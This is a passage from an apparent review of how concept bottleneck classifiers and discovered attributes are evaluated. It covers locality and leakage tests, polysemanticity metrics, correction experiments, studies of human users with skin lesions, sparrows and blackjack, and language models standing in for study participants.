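Sinha and Zhang point out that nothing in the usual training ties an attribute to a particular part of the image. One can check the connection by blacking out the region that shows the attribute. If a model predicts the colour of a bird's tail from the tail itself, hiding the tail should change the score much more than hiding an unrelated part.

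*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) found that, on the bird dataset, hiding the relevant region changed a model's scores barely more than hiding an unrelated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average changes were 0.113 and 0.107 for an ordinary bottleneck, and 0.053 and 0.052 for Label-free CBM. The models could evidently infer the tail from the head and body. On photographs of everyday objects, the ordinary bottleneck did somewhat better, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

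Raman and colleagues also explain why high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model already knows $s$ other attributes that serve as clues to tail colour. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when present it is right with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A predictor that never looks at the tail can then have an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s,$$

where the second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that are each present in 30% of images and right 98% of the time, the error is at most $0.02 + 0.028$, or about 5%. So a model could be 95% accurate on tail colour without using a single pixel of the tail. More varied training data helps, because it breaks up the combinations that make such clues reliable.

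Hiding regions can also make a model look better than it is. In a simpler experiment, each image contained separate shapes, each a triangle or a square, and no shape gave any information about the others. A seven-layer model recognised every shape. Hiding the relevant shape changed its score by 0.500, while hiding another changed it by only 0.052, so the model seemed to rely mainly on the relevant shape. But Raman and colleagues could completely reverse the score by searching for the most damaging change outside the relevant region. Their search allowed changes of any size, so some of the resulting images would never occur in practice.

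Alshami and colleagues used *attribution maps* instead, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. Their measure is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the region where annotators marked the attribute. They tested the six label-trained models on birds and on two datasets of object parts, PartImageNet (40 parts, 158 classes) and Pascal-Part (89 parts, 20 classes):

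| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute accuracy | 72–96% | 98–99% | 77–97% |
| Evidence inside the right region | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Class accuracy, binary scores | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Class accuracy, continuous scores | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Class accuracy, standard network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The model with Almudévar and colleagues' penalty had both of the low attribute accuracies (72% and 77%). The other models were at least 95% accurate in every case.

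Small parts tend to receive a smaller share of the evidence, so the scores should be compared with a baseline. Based on the average part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list, a map that spread its evidence evenly over the whole photograph would score about 7% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The models beat that baseline on PartImageNet, but only barely on Pascal-Part.

The result depends on the method used to draw the map. The table uses Grad-CAM. On birds, a sharper variant called Guided Grad-CAM put 53% to 68% of the evidence in the right place, and a third method put 22% to 29% there. Grad-CAM and the third method ranked the six models in unrelated orders on birds, so the test can't reliably identify the best model. On Pascal-Part, though, no method put more than 10% of the evidence in the right place.

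### Binary and continuous scores

The PartImageNet results also show leakage unusually clearly. The dataset's 40 parts are coarse, such as "bird head" and "car body", and many classes share the same ones. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true yes-or-no values of all 40, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. The three models with binary scores reached 9% to 10%, close to that limit, while the three with continuous scores reached 71% to 75%.

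Most of that accuracy must therefore come from leakage through the exact values of the scores. Explaining a correct species prediction by "bird head" and "bird wing" would leave out nearly all the information that identified the species. Attribute accuracy does not reveal this leakage, since it was at least 98% for all six models.

The benchmark's own leakage measure is consistent with this, showing almost no leakage from binary scores and more from continuous ones. But it averages over individual attributes, so it may understate the leakage from 40 scores together.

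The Pascal-Part results are harder to interpret. Continuous scores had an advantage there too, but the three binary models ranged from 52% to 70% with the same attributes, so some of the gap probably comes from difficulty training them. On birds, where 112 attributes describe the species fairly well, binary scores worked almost as well as continuous ones.

### Deleting attributes

If an explanation lists five attributes, removing those five should cause most of the loss in accuracy. Alshami and colleagues rank the attributes for each class by how much the correct class's logit changes when they set an attribute to zero. They then delete attributes in that order, record the accuracy after each deletion, and average the results.

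On birds, this average was between 0.07 and 0.11 for five of the label-trained models, meaning their accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. It was 0.47 for the concept embedding model, which represents each attribute as a vector of 16 numbers instead of a single score. That model's predictions depend on so many attributes that a short list would explain them poorly.

Accuracy also fell sharply after a few deletions for most of the five unsupervised bottlenecks in the benchmark. CFM's accuracy fell more gradually on birds and PartImageNet.

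With a linear head, deleting an attribute changes the logit by that attribute's contribution, which the explanation already lists. The test shows how many attributes a reader needs to look at, but not whether their names are right. Deleting a patch detector misnamed "smooth border" would hurt accuracy just as much as deleting a real border detector.

### Whether an attribute has one meaning

An attribute that responds to both dog ears and car wheels is *polysemantic* (it has several meanings), and no short name fits it. Three of the five unsupervised bottlenecks come from the earlier section on sparse autoencoders. They are Discover-then-Name, CFM and MSAE, the nested autoencoder by Zaigrajew and colleagues. The other two are D-CBM, which clusters similar image segments, and SALF-CBM, which uses CLIP to score attributes at different places in an image.

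Alshami and colleagues first measure *coherence*. For each image that activates an attribute, they use an attribution map to find the region responsible and describe it with DINO features. Coherence is the average similarity between these descriptions, and it would be close to 1 if the regions looked alike.

A high average can still hide two distinct groups, so they add a *visual polysemanticity score*. It takes the regions from an attribute's 15 top images, sorts them into two to six clusters, and checks how well separated the clusters are. The score is the share of attributes whose clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. These are the results on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, at a low threshold:

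| Bottleneck | Coherence | Attributes with several visual meanings |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.35 | 39% |
| CFM | 0.27 | 33% |
| D-CBM | 0.19 | 38% |
| Discover-then-Name | 0.19 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.16 | 65% |

Coherence was weak throughout. It was lower on the two datasets of object parts than on birds, so it could also be low for fine details such as the edge of a lesion.

The two models with Matryoshka (nested) dictionaries, MSAE and CFM, do best overall. The fairest comparison is between MSAE and Discover-then-Name, because both use the same size of CLIP model, 6,144 dictionary entries and the same kind of attribution map. MSAE is clearly better on both measures, but nesting may not be the only reason. MSAE had 256 active entries per image in the main experiments, while Discover-then-Name had about 615, and an entry that is active on a large share of all images is unlikely to have a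 specific meaning. CFM's lead is harder to judge because CFM supplies its own attribution maps.

An older measure, *concept polysemantic entropy*, gives nearly the opposite result. A vision-language model describes the highlighted regions in short phrases, and the more varied the phrases, the higher the score. By this measure, all five bottlenecks are highly polysemantic, and MSAE and CFM are among the worst.

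The two measures can disagree because they count different things. If a language model labels similar-looking patches "feather", "plumage" and "wing", and the method doesn't merge these phrases, the entropy rises. Conversely, an attribute for stripes might score poorly on the visual measure because it responds to zebras, shirts and road crossings, which have one meaning in common but form three visual clusters.

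Alshami and colleagues asked 45 participants to judge 60 attributes to see which measure agrees better with people. The participants agreed with each other reasonably well, and their judgements correlated at 0.51 with the visual score and at 0.18 with the entropy. This favours the visual score, but even that accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how people ranked the attributes. The reported *p*-values are also puzzling. With 60 attributes, a correlation of 0.18 would have a *p*-value of about 0.18, but Alshami and colleagues report 0.002, and they report a higher *p*-value, 0.023, for the much stronger correlation. They don't claim that the difference between the two correlations is statistically significant.

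The benchmark's last measure for sparse autoencoders checks whether dictionary vectors point in different directions. All three autoencoders score close to the maximum of 1. That is easy to achieve, since random vectors with 768 numbers each would score about 0.99.

None of these measures for unsupervised models uses the attributes' names. They can show that an attribute is too muddled to name, but an attribute that responds consistently to calibration patches would pass them all, even if it were named "smooth border". Alshami and colleagues describe their metrics as diagnostic and caution that the results depend on the choice of maps, features and masking.

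### Changing the scores

Alshami and colleagues also add leakage, misplaced evidence and poor separation between attributes into a single score, "intervention risk". The score estimates how badly corrections might go, but it doesn't measure what happens when someone makes them.

Results from actual corrections depend on how one chooses them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a written caption of each image. On the flower classes that the classifier most often got wrong, adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the phrase was always a leading attribute of the correct class, whether or not the image showed it, so the edit partly revealed the correct class.

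A fairer test replaces each score with the attribute's true value. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that this made two existing bottlenecks less accurate on birds and helped only its own model, which learns to tie attributes to image regions. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also supplies wrong values, which should hurt a classifier that uses its attributes. A classifier that barely reacts to either true or wrong values probably gets its information some other way.

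#### The robot benchmark

The most controlled evidence comes from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generate pictures of robots from known body parts, such as a round or square head, and label each robot a "Glorp" or a "Drent" using a rule they wrote. They therefore know the true value of every attribute and which attributes determine the label.

They compare five sets of attributes. The first contains seven body parts from the rule. The second, which they call "discovered", contains what annotators would list after seeing a limited sample of robots, though no model found it in a latent space. It replaces "pointy or flat foot" with the six specific foot shapes in the sample, while the test robots have ten foot shapes. The third uses the same list as the second, but with labels from CLIP instead of true labels. In the last two, a language model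 or CLIP also chooses the attributes.

The table shows accuracy before and after replacing scores with the true labels. The procedure corrects scores only for robots whose predicted type seems likely to change.

| Attributes | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Listed from a sample, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
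| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

A standard network was 88% accurate. A bottleneck with the right attributes starts out less accurate than that but becomes more accurate after a single correction per robot, which is how the method should work. With machine-labelled attributes, giving the classifier the true attribute values reduces its accuracy to near chance.

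To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the procedure with the model's own answers in place of a person's corrections. They rounded the model's score for an attribute to yes or no and fed that answer back in. If the classifier used only the yes-or-no answer, its predictions should not change. For the first two sets, the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy stayed exactly the same.

Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points when CLIP's labels replaced the scores and by 14.7 points when the true values did. For the attributes that a language model wrote, both drops were 7.8 points. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the exact scores, so the classifier had been relying on leakage, much as a head can use the difference between border scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

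Part of the drop might also come from how these models convert yes-or-no values into scores. A "yes" becomes the 95th percentile of the attribute's scores and a "no" becomes the 5th. A robot with several scores at these extremes may be unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the head on yes-or-no scores would help to separate the two explanations.

This test, like Mahinpei and colleagues' comparison of continuous and yes-or-no scores, works for attributes from a latent space. It needs only a cut-off between "yes" and "no", and zero is a natural choice for a sparse autoencoder.

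The same thing happened with real photographs. On a lesion dataset with seven clinician-labelled attributes, correcting all seven raised a bottleneck's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. Correcting up to two attributes lowered Label-free CBM's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all seven brought it back only to 68.8%. On 25 bird species, full correction raised one model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird results come from a single run.

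Corrections also can't supply an attribute that is missing from the list. In the robot test set, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that the sample didn't contain. With every listed attribute corrected, the bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Three more elaborate architectures, which can let extra information bypass the attributes, didn't beat the standard network either.

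With CLIP's labels, the accuracy of one of these, the concept embedding model, stayed at 84.8% after every attribute was open to correction. This stability is weak evidence of robustness, because the procedure selected only about 5% of the robots for correction. Changing a robot's attributes seldom seemed likely to change the prediction.

The gain from corrections also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the attribute questions correctly, but the expert's answers recovered 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The difference arose because the language model's answers about knees, the attribute that most often needed correction, were guesses.

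A reasonable-looking restriction on the head can also make corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, although its true value is negative. Training drove the weight to zero, which raised accuracy before corrections because the detector couldn't recognise knees anyway. But correcting every attribute added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

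Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their accuracies may be higher than those on real tasks. The benchmark also doesn't include attributes from a VAE or an unsupervised sparse autoencoder. But those methods often also use a head that learns from continuous scores, which is the feature that caused the problem.

### A test sequence for accepting or rejecting a classifier

Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier's explanations could run the following tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The test images should be new, and lesion images should ideally come from another clinic. It is best to decide what counts as a large change before seeing any results.

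1. **Feed the classifier its own yes-or-no answers.** Then retrain the head on those answers and test it again. For a real measurement such as diameter, use several size bands instead of two. Reject the classifier if accuracy falls a lot both times, unless experts can show that the finer differences between scores match real differences in the attribute.
2. **Count the attributes that matter.** Delete them in order of influence until accuracy collapses. Reject the classifier if the list is too long for its users to read, or if unnamed attributes or a side channel supply a large part of a typical score.
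3. **Look at examples of each attribute on that list.** Include weak activations and near misses as well as top images, and have at least two people describe them separately. An attribute fails if they can't agree on one meaning.
4. **Edit the images.** Change only the named attribute, then change only a likely shortcut, such as a calibration patch, body hair or the colour of the surrounding skin. People should check that the edits look right. An attribute fails if its score reacts more to the shortcut than to the named attribute, or if it keeps reporting something that the edit has removed.
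5. **Replace scores with experts' judgements.** Try deliberately wrong values too. Reject the classifier if true values lower its accuracy, or if neither true nor false values make much difference.

If an attribute fails step 3 or 4, the developers can rename or remove it, retrain the head and start again. If removing the attribute makes the classifier too inaccurate, its accuracy depended on a misnamed attribute. The classifier might still be useful as a black box, but a doctor shouldn't treat its list of attributes as the reasons for a diagnosis.

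## Whether people understand and correct these classifiers better

A lesion classifier may not help a dermatologist even if its attributes are correctly named and drive its predictions. The dermatologist may ignore the attributes, misread them or trust them too much. Finding out whether such classifiers help requires studying people who use them.

### What to measure

Four measures are useful:

- *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct.
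- *Team accuracy* is how often a person who sees the classifier's output gives the right answer. It means little without comparisons, especially with the person alone, the classifier alone, and a person who sees only the predicted class.
- *Error detection* is how often the person gives the right answer when the classifier is wrong.
- *Justified trust* means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

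How often people agree with a classifier is a poor measure of whether their trust in it is justified. Suppose a classifier that chooses between two diagnoses is right on 80 of 100 lesions, and two doctors each agree with it on 85. One doctor accepts 75 correct diagnoses and 10 wrong ones, and gets 85 lesions right because she rejects the other 10 wrong diagnoses. The other doctor accepts 68 correct diagnoses and 17 wrong ones, and gets 71 lesions right.

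Whether people like an explanation is separate from all four questions. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants said a classifier was fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

People can also misjudge how well they understand a model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared three generative models of simple shapes: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose five dimensions were the true factors. In one task, participants looked at traversals or example images and guessed whether a dimension's value was low, medium or high. Their confidence and self-rated understanding were almost the same for all three models. In another task, participants moved five sliders, one per dimension, to turn one image into another. They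 completed 15% of these puzzles with the plain autoencoder, 51% with the VAE and 75% with the true factors.

The slider task involved no classifier, and only 15 people did it with these shapes. But it is direct evidence that separated dimensions are easier for people to use, an assumption behind disentanglement scores that the scores don't test. In the guessing task, people could apparently succeed by matching pictures without working out what a dimension meant.

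Attributes can also be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the classifier. In *Explaining in Style*, people matched animations of leaf attributes about equally well for StylEx (91.6%) and an older method (91.0%), but changing the older method's attributes had little effect on the classifier's output.

### Emails and sparrows

The most informative experiments on team accuracy used attributes that people had defined and labelled. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these experiments, with 705 participants and 6,959 classifications in total. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, a familiar task whose attributes, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task whose attributes, such as "striped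 chest", were easy to see.

Each classifier had six attributes and a linear head. Each participant received one of four kinds of support, chosen at random. Participants then classified ten items, eight of which the classifier got right, and did not learn whether their own answers were correct.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
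| Predicted class and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and attributes that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly from each other. But seeing the attributes helped people catch mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw fixed attributes were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class.

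On sparrows, both versions with attributes did significantly better than no support, but not significantly better than the predicted class alone. The predicted class alone did not do significantly better than no support.

Of the 86 people who could change attributes, 30 never did. Bogani and colleagues found a significant advantage only after leaving those 30 out. The other 56 reached 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the predicted class (*p* = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because people who choose to change attributes may be more careful in general. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation. But they excluded 38% of recruits from the sparrow task for inattention, against 9% from the email task, so carefulness could have mattered more for sparrows.

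Most of the seven-point advantage also came from birds that the classifier got right. Active users were 91% accurate on those birds, compared with 85% for people who saw only the predicted class. These birds made up four fifths of the items, so they account for nearly five of the seven points. When the classifier was wrong, active users were right 65% of the time. The overall figures imply roughly 69% for people with no support, so even active users probably did no better on the misclassified birds than they would have alone.

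People used the controls sensibly, changing 33% of the sparrow attributes that the classifier had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow classifications were more accurate when people had changed something (88% against 79%), but email classifications were not (82% against 83%).

Trust in the classifier didn't differ significantly overall. Agreement that the system could outperform a novice was slightly lower among people who actually changed attributes than among people who saw only the predicted class. That could be a reasonable response to seeing the system's mistakes.

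Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are most likely to help when the task feels hard, the attributes are easy to recognise and people interact with the model. This fits their results, but they didn't test the three conditions separately. The sparrow task was less familiar and also had clearer attributes, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

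*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. For a second opinion, they had a bottleneck model with 22 clinical attributes, whose scores they could change with sliders. Half of them also saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced each score.

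The participants were right 78.3% of the time, while the classifier was right on 70% of the same photographs. But none of the participants diagnosed without the classifier, so they might have done as well on their own. Accuracy was almost identical for the seven who used the sliders (78.6%) and the five who didn't (78.0%).

Their changes generally left the attribute scores at least as accurate as before, but didn't reliably improve the classifier's diagnosis. Koh and colleagues got a more encouraging result by replacing scores with the dataset's labels. One reason for the difference may be that people use sliders to explore as well as to correct mistakes. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 changes as exploration, such as moving a score to an intermediate value to see what would happen.

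Participants agreed with the classifier's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped people match their trust to the classifier's real accuracy. But participants may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck. Its attributes included the total of the player's cards. There were eight groups of 13, half with an accurate model and half with a less accurate one. These are the shares of best moves in the groups without sliders:

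| Advice | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and attributes | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the attributes improved play (*p* = 0.042 on a one-tailed test). Adding sliders brought no significant further improvement, and fewer than half of the people who had them used them. Using the sliders was associated with more agreement with the model (86.7% against 77.1%). Since accuracy did not clearly improve, some of the extra trust may have been misplaced.

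The accurate model chose the best move 98.9% of the time in its own tests, so even the best group would have done better by copying it.

### How many attributes people can use

Both teams kept their lists short because Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred to see no more than 32 attributes. Bogani and colleagues used six to limit mental effort, and Furby and colleagues put their 22 in a scrolling list. The limit of 32 reflects preference, and the number at which people's decisions start to suffer might be lower or higher.

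Classifiers built on discovered attributes often exceed these numbers. AnyBottle's list for skin lesions, for example, has 447 attributes. Showing only the attributes that matter for a given image would help, as long as the explanation also gives the total contribution of the rest.

Matthew Barker and colleagues found in 2023 that the attributes people picked out varied widely, and that a classifier did worse with them than with attributes the model had identified. So the most useful attributes for prediction may not be the ones people would look for.

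### Studies with discovered attributes

Sixt and colleagues tested whether discovered attributes help people find out what a classifier relies on. They invented two animals made of blocks, so participants couldn't use prior knowledge. The animals differed mainly in leg position, but the classifier also relied on their colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks. Participants judged whether each of five properties mattered to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time.

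Each participant saw one of three explanations. The simplest was a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. Another showed each animal changing gradually as its score rose, much like a traversal. The last used attributes from matrix factorisation, with example images and highlighted regions but no names. The analysis used answers from 192 of the 240 people who completed the study.

| Explanation | All five properties | Legs | Colour | Background (irrelevant) |
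|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Gradually changed images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered attributes | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People with the discovered attributes did worse than chance, and most of them wrongly thought the background mattered. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they didn't separate its colour from its shape. The five attributes were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34). A bottleneck with named attributes and visible weights might do better, but the study shows that an explanation can fail badly when people have to work out what each attribute means from highlighted examples.

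The changed images are more promising for VAEs and GANs. They were no better than the grid overall, but they made the legs and the colour easier to spot. However, the background also changed very slightly along with the relevant properties, and twelve people noticed this and concluded that the background was relevant. A lesion traversal that slightly altered the skin tone could mislead a doctor in the same way.

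*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on text. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 attributes from class labels alone. Each attribute gives every word a weight, and the sum of these weights is the attribute's score. A linear head predicts the class from these scores. One language model describes each attribute from its strongest examples, and another uses the description to mark matching words in new texts. Further training then penalises differences between those marks and the attribute's weights.

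The main test, with 24 participants, used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants classified each text themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. Their agreement with the model rose from 81% to 98% on beer reviews and from 71% to 87% on news.

However, the explanation stayed on the screen while people predicted the classifier's output, and it showed how much each attribute contributed to the competing classes. People could therefore predict the output by seeing which class had the larger contributions, without understanding the attributes. The test shows that people could read the explanations, but not that they had learned how the classifier would treat a new text.

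An older method, Cockatiel, did almost as well, at 97% and 83%. If three people judged each text, as the paper describes, the two methods differ by one answer in 60 on beer reviews and two in 60 on news.

A separate test is better evidence that the attributes have recognisable meanings. Participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that didn't belong to the same attribute as the others. They were right 75% of the time on beer reviews and 90% on news, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

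In other studies of discovered attributes, people mostly judge the attributes themselves, as in the study by Alshami and colleagues. Bogani and colleagues also mention studies of UCBM and Discover-then-Name in which people found the explanations easy to interpret.

### What carries over from labelled attributes

None of the studies above gave people a classifier built on discovered attributes and measured whether they made better decisions with it. The sparrow result is probably a best case for such a classifier, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six attributes were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. With emails, changing the attributes brought no improvement, and many discovered attributes are harder to recognise than "time pressure" in an email.

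Corrections are even less likely to carry over. A participant could switch "striped chest" on or off, but a VAE dimension has no natural "yes" or "no". Setting an attribute to its correct value may also make the prediction worse than leaving it alone, as it did for the bottlenecks with machine-labelled attributes in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot test.

The problems seem more likely to carry over to discovered attributes, because they don't depend on where the attributes came from. About a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never used the controls, and the blackjack players may have trusted the model too much. But discovered attributes might teach experts signs they didn't know, which a study with a list of familiar attributes can't test.

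### Language models in place of participants

Studies of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to predict the classifier's output instead. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, an explanation of which attributes matter for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each one.
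3. It predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without any explanation.

If $\Psi$ is the language model, $f$ the classifier and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the new texts, the score is the share of matching answers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)\big].$$

The beer and news study avoids the problem by withholding explanations in the last phase, so the language model has to apply what it learned to new texts.

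The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compare ways of discovering attributes in text classifiers. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and sparse autoencoders and ICA tied for second. PCA and a closely related method ranked below giving no explanation. The ranking covered 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, which would be impossible with people. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

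In these results, explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini had the real class names. They helped only when names such as "surgeon" were replaced with labels such as "Class 0".

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigated why by giving other language models only the task description and the real class names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, these models still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct class would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, it had to make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier got wrong. Apparently many of the same texts were hard for both.

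Adding explanations usually changed few predictions. For one set of medical professions, a sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another method used "professor" and "faculty". Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models couldn't solve the task as easily without them.

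Hiding the class names creates a different loophole, because an explanation can then score well by revealing them. The researchers tested a useless explanation that only names the predicted class, so that "Class 0" comes with the attribute "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method. An attribute that nearly restates the class, like some of M-CBM's melanoma attributes, could benefit in the same way.

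These results don't prove that language models ignore explanations, because the 2026 experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, which are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, using the useless explanation as a baseline, and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. Studies of people need similar precautions, because Sun and colleagues' participants matched the classifier on 71% to 81% of texts before they saw any explanation.
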